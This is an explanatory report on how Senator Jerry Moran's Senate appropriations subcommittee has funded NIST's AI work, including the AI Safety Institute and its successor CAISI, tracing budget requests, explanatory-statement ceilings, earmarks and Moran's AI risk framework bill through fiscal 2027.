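# Jerry Moran and federal funding for NIST's artificial intelligence work

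## How does Moran's subcommittee decide what NIST can spend on AI?

Jerry Moran, a Republican senator from Kansas since 2011, chairs the Senate Appropriations Subcommittee on Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (the CJS subcommittee). It is one of twelve subcommittees that each draft one of the annual bills funding the federal government. Moran also chaired it in the Congress of 2019 to 2021, when the New Hampshire Democrat Jeanne Shaheen was ranking member, the minority party's senior member. After Democrats took control of the Senate in early 2021, Shaheen became chair and Moran served as ranking member until January 2025. He has chaired the subcommittee again since then, with Chris Van Hollen of Maryland as ranking member.

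The subcommittee's bill funds the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement science and technical standards. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, told the House Science Committee in her 2024 testimony, *Examining NIST’s Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*, that the agency's atomic clock supplies the timestamps on stock trades, its cryptography standards protect credit card numbers, and its investigations of collapsed buildings inform building codes. Its best-known AI product is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary 2023 guidance for finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems.

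President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 gave NIST a larger part in AI. In November, the vice president and the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the US AI Safety Institute, a NIST office to test advanced systems and develop guidance on their safety. Locascio told the House committee that NIST was seeking money for the order and the institute, and would use it to build testing infrastructure, improve evaluation methods, write technical guidance on risk and study how to develop AI safely.

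In June 2025 Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI, with an emphasis on innovation and national security. The Senate committee's instructions still addressed safety after the change. In its report the following month, *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), the committee put CAISI's money under the heading "AI Safety Testing and Evaluations". It told NIST to give priority to AI capabilities that could cause large-scale catastrophic harm, and encouraged it to prepare to test the most capable models before their release. Moran submitted the report on behalf of the committee, which is responsible for its wording.

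The office has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The spending documents for 2026 use the earlier name, CAISI.

### One year's money, from request to spending plan

Fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026, is a good year to follow because the president and the Senate committee wanted very different things.

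The process starts with the president's budget request. The administration asked for $833 million for NIST, compared with $1.157 billion the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). Congress can ignore a request, and it largely ignored this one. The request still matters when Congress gives no direction of its own, because the bill's rules on moving money then have an agency start from the purposes in the president's budget.

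The subcommittee then holds hearings to question officials about the request. The Commerce Secretary usually answers for the whole department, including NIST. Locascio's 2024 testimony was separate from this process because she spoke to the House Science Committee, which writes laws about NIST's powers but does not provide its annual funding.

The full Appropriations Committee sets the subcommittee's spending limit by dividing its overall total among the twelve subcommittees. These shares are called 302(b) allocations, after a section of the Congressional Budget Act of 1974. Each committee report must compare the bill with that limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations Report Language*. Under the CJS limit, NIST competes with NASA, the FBI, the federal prisons and the National Science Foundation. The Senate's 2026 bill totaled about $83 billion, with about 2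 percent for NIST and $6 million for CAISI. A chairman can increase funding for an office of CAISI's size while taking almost no money from the other agencies in the bill. Raising NIST's whole budget is harder because the money has to come from those agencies.

The subcommittee then drafts the bill and a report explaining it, and the chairman has the most say at this stage. According to an older Congressional Research Service guide, the subcommittee chair directs the writing of the report language. He and his staff choose which requests from colleagues to include, what amount to list for an office, and whether the wording is "directs" or only "encourages".

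His draft still has to pass markup, the session where the full committee amends and votes on a bill. The committee approved the 2026 bill 19 to 10 in July 2025, according to its majority's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*. The committee recommended $1.605 billion for NIST, nearly twice the president's request.

The House writes its own version of the bill. Its subcommittee gave NIST $1.28 billion, MeriTalk reported, and negotiators from the two chambers had to reconcile the bills and the guidance that came with them. They agreed on $1.847 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's summary, which was more than either chamber had proposed. They also changed CAISI's $6 million to "up to" $10 million. Their instructions on how agencies should divide and use the money appear in an explanatory statement, which the chairman of the House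 committee submitted for 2026. By then, a line that began in Moran's draft is the work of several people, and such statements do not normally record who asked for which sentence.

Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override his veto. The House took up the 2026 bill on January 8, 2026, more than three months after the fiscal year had begun. Congress covers such gaps with a continuing resolution, a law that keeps agencies running, usually at earlier levels. Congress never passed a regular bill for fiscal year 2025. A continuing resolution signed in March 2025 covered the whole year, which left the subcommittee's chairman very little to write.

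Once the spending bill becomes law, the agencies have 45 days to send the appropriations committees a spending plan. This last step depends on the administration's cooperation. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the Commerce Department had failed to provide a substantive plan for 2025, and in response reduced the department's freedom to transfer money between accounts.

### Why CAISI is missing from the bill itself

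NIST's paragraphs in the 2026 act do not mention the AI office, and they leave AI to the explanatory statement. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) gives $1,249,239,000 for the "necessary expenses" of NIST under Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS), the account that pays for its laboratories and AI work. NIST may move no more than $9 million of this to a working capital fund, must spend $405 million on a list of named projects, and may spend no more than $5,000 on official receptions.

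Putting a lump sum in the law and the details in a statement lets an agency adjust to events without waiting for a new act. It also lets the committees give guidance on dozens of small programs without writing each one into law. But Congress could have set a binding amount for AI. The same act binds the Economic Development Administration, another Commerce agency, to the amounts in a table in the explanatory statement, and does much the same for most of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's budget.

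The difference matters because explanatory statements are not law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, generally treats them as informational, but as binding where the act's own words refer to them. GAO found such a reference in seven provisions of a 2007 spending law. The 2026 act has a section on its explanatory statement, but that section only gives the statement the same effect as one from a formal House–Senate conference, and conference statements have no statutory force either.

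Courts have taken the same view. A 2013 act of Congress gave the FBI $500,000 to review how it had carried out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, and the accompanying explanatory statement called for a report on the results. Plaintiffs later sued because the report left out evidence they considered important. In 2020 a federal court found that the FBI had no legal duty to write a report, since the act funded only the review.

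### A ceiling for CAISI and a floor for NIST

The 2026 explanatory statement, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, sets a minimum for NIST's AI research and measurement work ("no less than $55,000,000") and a maximum for CAISI ("up to $10,000,000").

If the smaller sum is part of the larger one, NIST could follow both instructions by spending $52 million on AI in its laboratories and $3 million on CAISI. It could also follow them by spending the whole $55 million in the laboratories and nothing on CAISI. The wording limits how much of NIST's AI budget can go to CAISI but doesn't guarantee CAISI any money.

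People who write about the money often report CAISI's $10 million maximum as the amount it was given. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of the House told House appropriators that Congress had provided $55 million "with $10 million allocated" to CAISI. The Associated Press story also gives the office's allocation as $10 million a year.

If the ceiling were in the act, exceeding it would be unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* explains that the Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to spend past a legal cap. In an explanatory statement, both the ceiling and the floor depend less on law than on NIST's need to return to the same subcommittee every year. An agency that ignored the last set of instructions can expect the subcommittee to object.

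Section 505 of the act also governs reprogramming, which means using money for something other than the purpose given in the bill or its explanatory statement. According to the Senate committee's report, an agency must write to the committee at least 30 days before it shifts more than $500,000 or 5 percent, whichever is less, between programs. For an office with $10 million, both thresholds are $500,000. It is less clear whether the rule would apply to a cut to CAISI. NIST would have to count the office as a separate program, and it could argue that spending less than an "up to" figure is consistent with what Congress specified.

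### An office that no law established

Congress normally acts twice on a program. An authorization sets up the program or defines its powers, and may suggest how much to spend; an appropriation provides the money. Congress can appropriate money without an authorization, and does so often enough that House and Senate rules require committee reports to list the cases. The AI Safety Institute did not need its own authorization or appropriation, because the Commerce Department created it inside NIST, which already had legal powers and a general account for "necessary expenses", including the institute's staff.

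The Commerce Department created NIST's AI testing office and can change it. Congress did not vote on either of the office's name changes. The Associated Press reported that the administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST was filling in. The office had also stopped publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked staff to report there informally. Critics fear for the independence of the office's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

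The appropriators have some influence over all this because section 505 also requires notice before an agency reorganizes or relocates an office, but the notice requirement doesn't let them block the change. A law establishing the office would do more. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced such a bill, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, which would also authorize the office's funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passed, the office would still need an appropriation from Moran's subcommittee and its House counterpart every year.

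### Earmarks and the size of NIST's budget

NIST's total funding can also rise steeply without any extra money for its laboratories. The usual reason is earmarks, which direct money to a named local project at a legislator's request. Congress currently limits them to non-profit recipients whose projects fit the agency's mission. NIST handles its share through a separate program, described in *Congressionally Identified Project Program (CIPP)* (2026). The Senate committee's report lists these earmarks as "external projects". Some may well pay for research, but the work belongs to the recipient, and the 2026 act forbids NIST to transfer the money to any other purpose.

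Earmarks account for all of the growth in the STRS account, which rose 46 percent, from $857 million in 2025 to $1.249 billion in 2026. Without the $405 million in earmarks, the 2026 total is $844 million, slightly less than the year before. The Congressional Research Service attributed the account's apparent $223 million drop in 2025 entirely to the continuing resolution, which left out the previous year's earmarks.

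## What did the AI Safety Institute receive for fiscal years 2024 and 2025?

For both years, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the AI Safety Institute but added no money to NIST's research budget for it. A Senate bill for 2025 would have raised the limit to $47.7 million, but it never became law. The institute also won $10 million from a government technology fund outside the CJS bill.

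### Four senators ask for $10 million

The Commerce Department announced the institute too late for the usual fiscal 2024 budget process. The Senate committee had approved its 2024 CJS bill on July 13, 2023, and the House subcommittee its own a day later, almost four months before the announcement. According to a tracker by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, the House draft provided $15 million for NIST's AI standards and risk framework, while the Senate draft directed NIST to continue that work. Any 2024 money for the institute had to go into the final text, which the two chambers were still negotiating.

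On January 5, 2024, more than three months into the fiscal year, four senators wrote to Shaheen and Moran, then the subcommittee's chair and ranking member, to request $10 million to establish the institute. The four were Republicans Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Democrats Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Maria Cantwell of Washington. The Office of Senator Todd Young (2024) published the letter.

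The senators understood that NIST would use the money to hire specialists in evaluating what AI systems can do and in red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. NIST would also set up a joint research center on testing methods and safety, and support a consortium to involve companies and other outside groups in the institute's work. In their letter, the senators also appealed to competition, calling the institute a "cost-effective" way to maintain American leadership in AI. They noted that 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on AI safety at a British summit in November 2023.

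Moran did not sign the letter, but this reveals little about his view because the request was addressed to him.

### Permission to spend from a smaller budget

The final CJS bill became law in March 2024. The four senators praised the law's "$10 million in initial funding" for the institute in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) published a coalition letter in April that also described the law as including $10 million.

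In a later coalition letter, Public Knowledge (2025), a technology policy nonprofit, cites the law's explanatory statement and writes that NIST "may use up to $10 million annually" to establish and operate the institute. This was a ceiling, like the one for 2026, so NIST could have spent much less and still followed the instruction.

The permission also came without new money. NIST's *FY 2025* budget summary shows the STRS account growing from $953 million in 2023 to $1.08 billion in 2024, but only because its earmarks more than tripled, from $62.5 million to $222.8 million. The rest of the account, which pays for NIST's own research, fell from $890.5 million to $857.2 million. NIST therefore had to fund the institute at the expense of other research, from a budget that had just lost $33 million.

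NIST's total budget fell from $1.627 billion to $1.46 billion, a cut of 10.3 percent. Both coalition letters objected to a cut of "over 10 percent", which is correct but overstates the damage to NIST's own work, because more than half of the reduction came from a fall in earmarks across NIST's accounts. Without earmarks, NIST lost $75.5 million, or about 6 percent. About $42 million of that came from building maintenance and repairs, although NIST quotes a National Academies estimate that about 63 percent of its research facilities already fell short of federal standards.

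Locascio told the House Science Committee on May 22, 2024, that the 2024 cuts had led to a hiring freeze, according to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024). NIST had also let go of students and postdoctoral researchers who were working on standards for electric vehicles, clinical measurement and biology. She said NIST was on track to meet every deadline in President Biden's AI executive order, but it would be "very, very tough moving forward" without additional funding for the institute. Agency heads usually ask Congress for more money, so her warning alone isn't strong evidence. The hiring freeze is stronger evidence, because the senators had wanted the $10 million partly to pay for new staff.

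### Ten million dollars from another fund

In July 2024 the Technology Modernization Fund awarded the institute $10 million, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). The money did not have to come out of NIST's research budget, so Shaheen and Moran did not need to make room for it in their bill. Congress created the fund in 2017 to help civilian agencies modernize their technology, and gave it an extra $1 billion in the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021, as MeriTalk reported.

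The institute was an unusual choice for a fund that mostly pays to replace old computer systems. The other award announced that day gave the Energy Department $3.8 million to upgrade a 15-year-old data portal for nuclear emergencies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses the fund, argued that federal agencies had no standard process for evaluating AI systems before using them. It said a central testing office could save the government billions of dollars. The institute was to build evaluation tools, test models and their safeguards, issue guidance and do technical research.

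The award equaled the institute's ceiling for the whole year. But it covered only one project, and the fund pays in increments, so the award was a poor substitute for a yearly budget for hiring permanent staff.

### The Senate's $47.7 million proposal for 2025

The Biden administration had already asked for more in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024), published that March. It requested an increase in AI funding from $35 million to $82.7 million and an increase in AI positions from 28 to 72. The additional $47.7 million was for the institute and for NIST's wider AI work, such as research on evaluations, technical guidance and help for organizations using the AI Risk Management Framework. The request did not divide the money between them.

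Much of the increase, about $27.5 million, would have gone outside NIST through research contracts and grants. Pay and benefits for the new staff came to less than $6 million. NIST proposed to measure success by the number of benchmarks it evaluated on newly built AI testbeds. It expected to evaluate three in 2025, rising to 12 in 2029, and none without the increase.

In the April 2024 letter, the coalition asked Moran, Shaheen and the leaders of the full Appropriations Committee to provide all $47.7 million. More than 80 groups joined, according to Public Knowledge's *Joint NIST AI Funding Letter to Congress*. The signers included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. These organizations disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but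 they avoided that dispute in the letter by arguing that any effective rules would first need good standards and tests.

The Senate Appropriations Committee approved its 2025 bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2024), on July 25, 2024. Shaheen led the drafting. The bill included $1.535 billion for NIST, about $75 million more than the year before and $36 million more than the administration had requested. Its paragraphs on NIST, like those in the 2026 act, do not mention the office, so any instructions about it would be in the accompanying Senate Report 118-198.

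In the statement *Americans for Responsible Innovation Applauds Inclusion of AI Funding* (2024), Eric Gastfriend, the advocacy group's executive director, wrote that the bill would let NIST use "up to" $47.7 million to expand and operate the institute.

The administration had wanted to add $47.7 million to NIST's AI budget and share it between the institute and other AI work. The committee allowed NIST to spend up to the same amount on the institute alone, but set no minimum. The institute could therefore have received more than the administration intended for it, or much less.

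Unlike in 2024, NIST would have had the money to use the permission. Excluding earmarks, the bill provided about $965 million for NIST's research, only $10 million less than the request and $108 million more than in 2024. NIST could have spent the full $47.7 million on the institute and still had at least $60 million more for its other research than the year before. That would have more than covered the $26 million that NIST expected inflation to add to the account's costs.

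Gastfriend credited the ceiling to a request from Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group did ask for the money, but the figure came from NIST's own budget request, made more than a month before the coalition letter. Gastfriend also thanked Moran by name, along with Shaheen and the two leaders of the full committee. Such thanks are routine and don't show which of them, if any, pushed for the institute.

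### What the continuing resolution kept

The bill never reached the Senate floor. The Senate committee approved 11 of its 12 spending bills for 2025, but the full Senate considered none of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025* (2025). Two short continuing resolutions kept the government open until March 14, 2025.

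The House Appropriations Committee released a bill to fund the government for the rest of the fiscal year on March 8, and the House passed it 217 to 213. Moran had become the subcommittee's chairman by then, but the Senate rejected all four amendments it considered and passed the bill unchanged, 54 to 46. President Trump signed it on March 15.

The new law, the *Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2025*, generally repeated the 2024 amounts under the same "authority and conditions". It had no explanatory statement, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the committee reports on the abandoned 2025 bills do not apply to it. The $47.7 million permission therefore lapsed.

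The reason the $10 million ceiling survived is less obvious, because the law continues the terms of the 2024 appropriations acts and the ceiling was only in an explanatory statement. Public Knowledge, in its letter, treats the law as extending the arrangement through September 30, 2025, and the text gives some support for this. Section 1111 cancels the earmarks listed in the 2024 statements but not their other instructions. Under Section 1113, the Commerce Department must send Congress a spending plan at least as detailed as the 2024 statement required. NIST therefore had good reason to keep following the old guidance.

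The law also held NIST's research budget at $857.2 million, with no increase for inflation. In June 2025, NIST official Christopher Szakal said in *NIST Budget Update* that the agency planned to "invest" $10 million of this in AI and $8 million in quantum science (Szakal 2025). He was probably describing money set aside for particular priorities, because NIST's 2025 request had put its existing quantum work alone at $54 million.

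The plan's $10 million for AI covered research, testing methods, guidance and standards in general. The plan did not mention the institute, so the $10 million is not necessarily the institute's budget, even though it matches the ceiling. By May 2025, NIST had also lost about 420 employees through voluntary departures and cuts to probationary staff.

The budget tables in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented the next year, have no line for the institute, so they don't show how much of the allowance NIST used. They do show that the allowance was small compared with NIST's budget. The table below compares each ceiling with NIST's total budget and with its research budget excluding earmarks.

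| | Ceiling for the institute | NIST total | Share of total | NIST research | Share of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 law | $10 million | $1,460.0 million | 0.68% | $857.2 million | 1.2% |
| Senate bill for 2025 (never enacted) | $47.7 million | $1,534.8 million | 3.1% | $965.2 million | 4.9% |
| 2025 continuing resolution | $10 million | $1,156.9 million | 0.86% | $857.2 million | 1.2% |

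The share of NIST's total funding that could go to the institute rose in 2025 only because the total no longer included earmarks. The institute's share of the research budget did not change, but the Senate bill would have allowed NIST to quadruple that share.

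## How has NIST's AI funding changed since Moran became chairman?

In January 2026, a year after Moran returned as chairman, Congress gave NIST a budget 60 percent larger than in 2025. Almost all of the increase went to earmarks, and NIST's laboratories received slightly less than before. Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI but kept the limit on CAISI spending at $10 million, the same as the AI Safety Institute's limit in 2024. For 2027, both chambers' proposals would leave NIST with less money for its own programs.

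### The administration's cut and the 2026 law

The administration had proposed cutting NIST's funding by 28 percent in 2026, to $831.9 million in the Congressional Research Service's updated table. The whole cut came from two proposals in NIST (2025). One would have ended the $175 million Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps small and medium-sized manufacturers. The other would have taken $150 million from STRS, more than a sixth of the account that pays for AI research.

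Moran's committee rejected both cuts. Its bill, S. 2354, kept the manufacturing program at its 2025 level and raised STRS to $1.007 billion. The House committee also kept the program but raised STRS less, to $980 million. The Senate bill included $325 million more for NIST than the House bill, mainly because the Senate committee added $298 million for construction and the House committee added none.

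The Senate committee's 19–10 vote on S. 2354 is poor evidence of how senators felt about NIST. The committee had backed the bill 21 to 6 a week earlier, Axios (2025) reported, but Democrats then objected to the administration's plans for the FBI's headquarters.

The final act, which President Trump signed on January 23, 2026, gave NIST $1.847 billion, more than twice his request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the act, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, describes $1.25 billion of that as funding for "research advances" in AI and other fields.

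That $1.25 billion is the whole STRS account, including earmarks. Congress blocked the $150 million cut, but funding for the laboratories still fell by $13.3 million from 2025, before adjusting for inflation, to the $843.9 million shown in budget slides from NIST (2026).

### How earmarks moved the totals

When the 2025 continuing resolution left out the previous year's earmarks, NIST's total fell by $303 million, almost exactly what they had been worth.

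Earmarks returned in 2026 at more than twice their previous size. STRS had $405.3 million in earmarks. The construction account had $385.9 million, of which $128 million was for NIST's own buildings and the remaining $257.9 million was for earmarks. Earmarks totaled $663.2 million, or 36 percent of NIST's budget, and made up 96 percent of the increase over 2025.

Excluding earmarks, NIST's budget barely changed. It was $1.157 billion in both 2024 and 2025, and $1.184 billion in 2026. Laboratory funding fell in 2026 despite the $27 million overall increase, while funding for construction and repairs at NIST's own sites rose by $40 million.

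Earmarks are probably also why the final act gave NIST more than either committee had proposed. The whole $242.6 million difference between S. 2354 and the act was in STRS. Members of each chamber request their own projects, and the negotiators seem to have kept both sets.

### What Congress told NIST to spend on AI in 2026

In a May 2025 letter, 24 organizations asked Moran, Van Hollen and the leaders of the full Appropriations Committee for another $47.7 million for NIST's AI work. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2025), published the letter. The signers included Anthropic, Carnegie Mellon University and the Future of Life Institute. They took the figure from the Biden administration's request for 2025 because the Trump administration had not yet submitted a detailed budget for NIST. Its May 2 outline had a single line on NIST and did not mention the agency's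 AI work.

Two months later, the Senate Appropriations Committee offered much less. In its report on S. 2354, the committee "provides $6,000,000" for CAISI "to advance AI research, standards, and testing". It then gives NIST's basic AI research the same amount as in 2024 "in addition", so CAISI's money would have been separate from the money for AI research.

The committee set NIST several other AI tasks without giving a sum for any of them:

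- It directed NIST to assess advanced AI models from foreign adversaries, including China, and to publish regular unclassified findings.
- It directed NIST to give priority to pandemic pathogens when developing tools to stop people from misusing AI to make dangerous genetic material.
- It encouraged a prize competition, within a year, for new ways to identify AI-generated content.
- It encouraged research on AI-enabled fraud and scams.

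NIST would have had to pay for all of this from its general laboratory budget. The committee also directed NIST to submit a detailed spending plan for its highest-priority laboratory programs. Such a plan could show the subcommittee what NIST was spending on AI, which the law's lump sum does not.

The final explanatory statement is less clear. As Federal Budget IQ quotes it, the $55 million minimum is for "NIST's ongoing AI research and measurement science efforts", and up to $10 million "is to expand on NIST's AI efforts through" CAISI.

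The $10 million is most likely part of the $55 million. The phrase "is to expand" seems to give a purpose for money already provided, whereas the Senate committee had written "In addition" when it meant separate sums. A coalition of outside groups read the statement the same way in an April 2026 letter to House appropriators, published by ARI (2026), but this is weak evidence because they cited a news story for the figures.

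If the two sums were separate, NIST could not count any CAISI spending toward the $55 million. If it then spent the maximum on CAISI, its AI total would be at least $65 million.

It is harder to tell how much new AI work the $55 million minimum required. NIST had put its existing AI funding at $35 million in its 2025 request. By that measure, the minimum was an increase of $20 million, less than half of what the 2025 coalition had asked for. The real increase may have been smaller, since NIST could count "measurement science" toward the minimum but had left it out of the earlier figure. NIST also had to take any increase from other research, because the laboratories' total budget fell.

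### The request and the House bill for 2027

For 2027, the administration requested $729.2 million for NIST's laboratory budget (STRS), according to NIST, which is $114.7 million less than the laboratories received in 2026. The request would add $17 million for AI, partly to expand CAISI, and cut NIST's other laboratory work by about $132 million.

The April 2026 coalition letter also concerned the 2027 budget. Its 26 signers, which were companies, universities, trade associations and advocacy groups, asked House appropriators to raise funding for NIST and CAISI above the 2026 level but did not name an amount. They put more weight on American competitiveness and the administration's AI Action Plan than the groups that wrote to Moran in 2025, which had stressed preventing the misuse of AI. Anthropic signed the 2025 letter but not this one.

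The House committee, by contrast, voted to cut funding for NIST's laboratories. It approved its bill 32 to 28 on May 13, 2026, according to fedbudgetguy's budget tracker, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* lists $77.3 billion for all the agencies in the bill, $670 million less than in 2026. NIST's laboratories received $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration had requested and 14 percent less than in 2026. The bill also included $274.6 million in STRS earmarks. The committee's Democrats criticized it for cutting research at NIST, NASA and the National Science Foundation.

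Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) reports that the House bill would give NIST about $1 billion, $160 million less than in 2026. Those figures are consistent only if both years' totals exclude earmarks. NIST had $1.184 billion without earmarks in 2026, and $160 million less is $1.024 billion.

### The Senate draft of November 2026

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft 2027 bill on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year. The text has Moran's name but no bill number, and a notice describes it as a draft "in preparation for markup". The date line still reads June 2026, which suggests that the committee had hoped to act much earlier.

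The draft provides $1.1 billion for NIST, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The summary lists AI among the fields that NIST and the National Science Foundation support, but it does not break down NIST's funding, mention CAISI, or specify whether the $1.1 billion includes earmarks.

NIST's own programs would lose at least $34 million whether or not the $1.1 billion includes earmarks, because they had $1.184 billion in 2026 and a figure that rounds to $1.1 billion must be below $1.15 billion. If earmarks are included, NIST's total would fall by about 40 percent from 2026, although much of the drop could come from having fewer earmarks.

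The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* also expresses support for AI research at NIST. The same sentence appeared in the committee's report the year before, so it is not a sign of a new priority.

The sum for NIST is smaller even though the draft totals $81.1 billion, about $3 billion more than the 2026 act. The Census Bureau would gain $454 million as it prepares for the 2030 census. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, would grow from $235 million to $414 million. Some of its work also concerns AI, because it polices sales of advanced chips to China. The bureau's increase is more than three times the $55 million minimum for AI at NIST.

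The table below shows NIST's funding at each stage in millions of dollars. A dash means the budget documents and summaries discussed here give no separate figure.

| | NIST total | STRS | STRS without earmarks | AI funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 law | 1,460.0 | 1,080.0 | 857.2 | Up to 10 for the institute |
| 2025 continuing resolution | 1,156.9 | 857.2 | 857.2 | Same ceiling, carried over |
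| 2026 request | 831.9 | 707.2 | 707.2 | — |
| 2026 Senate committee bill | 1,604.5 | 1,006.6 | — | 6 for CAISI, plus AI research at its 2024 level |
| 2026 law | 1,847.1 | 1,249.2 | 843.9 | At least 55 for AI; up to 10 for CAISI |
| 2027 request | — | 729.2 | 729.2 | 17 more for AI, including CAISI |
| 2027 House committee bill | — | 1,000.0 | 725.4 | — |
| 2027 Senate draft | About 1,100 | — | — | — |

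### The December 11 deadline

The Senate Appropriations Committee released the last five of its fiscal 2027 bills on November 16, leaving little time to negotiate with the House before the continuing resolution funding the government expires on December 11, 2026. Negotiations were still under way in November, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group. The foundation argues that Congress also needs stronger wording to stop the administration from delaying or redirecting research money.

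NIST's laboratories might get more money if Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution, like the one for 2025, instead of a new spending bill. The resolution would remove the earmarks but repeat the rest of the 2026 budget. The laboratories would keep their $843.9 million, $118.5 million more than in the House bill. NIST as a whole would have about $1.18 billion for its own programs, more than under either chamber's proposal.

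CAISI would have less to gain because Congress would not have approved the $17 million increase for AI, and NIST would probably keep treating $10 million as CAISI's funding limit.

### Bills to establish the center in law

Two House bills deal with CAISI's legal status. The House Science Committee advanced one of them, the Obernolte bill, in June 2026. The other, H.R. 8516, is a much broader AI bill that begins with a section on the center and also covers protection for AI whistleblowers, AI impersonation of federal officials, and AI education. Moran cannot cosponsor either bill because senators can cosponsor only Senate legislation.

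## What has Moran said about the value of NIST's AI work?

Moran has clearly supported NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and in 2023 he introduced a bill to make federal agencies follow it. His support for NIST's research budget is less clear. In his statements on the annual spending bills, he praises scientific research without naming NIST or AI, and at hearings he has mostly defended NIST's program for small manufacturers. He did not mention the AI Safety Institute or CAISI in those statements or in his questions at the 2025 and 2026 budget hearings. He came closest when he cosponsored a 2024 bill that would have let the institute advise AI companies.

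### The bill to make agencies follow NIST's guidelines

NIST wrote the framework at Congress's direction and released it in January 2023. It divides the work of handling AI risks into four functions. An organization sets rules and responsibilities for its AI systems ("govern"), works out where it will use a system and whom the system could harm ("map"), tests for those risks and tracks them ("measure"), and decides which to deal with and how ("manage"). Companies and agencies could adopt all, some or none of the framework.

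On November 2, 2023, Moran and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced S. 3205, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023*, which would have made NIST's voluntary AI risk framework mandatory for federal agencies. In a press release from his office, *Sens. Moran, Warner Introduce Legislation to Establish AI Guidelines for Federal Government* (2023), Moran said he expected AI to make government more efficient but thought it would be "naïve" to ignore the risks, and he cited threats to data privacy and the difficulty of verifying AI-generated data. Both senators' summary of the bill also listed misinformation and a lack of accountability, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill would require federal agencies to use AI risk framework*.

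Moran called NIST's guidelines "sensible" but did not discuss their content. He argued that private companies already used them, so agencies should too, to protect the public as the government adopted AI. Workday, a software company that supported the bill, described itself as an early adopter of the framework. Neither Moran nor the companies backing the bill gave figures for how many others had adopted it.

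The bill would have given NIST a year to write guidance for agencies on using the framework. The White House's Office of Management and Budget would then have had 180 days to make that guidance compulsory, and agency heads would have had to make their AI policies consistent with it. New purchasing rules were due a year later, about two and a half years after the bill became law. The bill also required GAO to study the framework's effect on agencies within the first year, before any agency would have had to use it.

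In his statement, Moran mentioned only agencies, but the bill also covered the companies that sell AI to them. A supplier would have had to attest that it met NIST's standards before an agency could buy from it. Contracts would have required suppliers to provide enough access to their data and models for testing. The framework would have stayed voluntary for everyone else, although Workday hoped the government's buying power would encourage wider use. The bill exempted national security systems, which include much of the government's military and intelligence computing.

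In addition to guidelines, the bill would have made NIST responsible for monitoring and reviewing all testing of the AI that agencies bought, warning agency heads about risks, and bringing outside experts together to develop testing standards. That would have been a lot of work for an agency whose 2025 budget request listed 28 existing AI positions, and the bill authorized no money for it. The bill also didn't mention the AI Safety Institute, which the administration announced the same month.

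S. 3205 was referred to the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Warner was its only cosponsor, and the American Institute of Physics' page *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023* lists no action after the bill's introduction. The House version, H.R. 6936, went to two committees, according to the R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Score* (2024). Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. S. 3205 is good evidence that Moran valued NIST's guidelines, but it does not show that he made them a priority.

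### The proposals on extreme AI risks

In April 2024 Moran joined Republican Mitt Romney of Utah, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island and independent Angus King of Maine in proposing federal oversight of the most advanced AI models. The senators wanted to prevent people from using such models to develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or to carry out cyberattacks.

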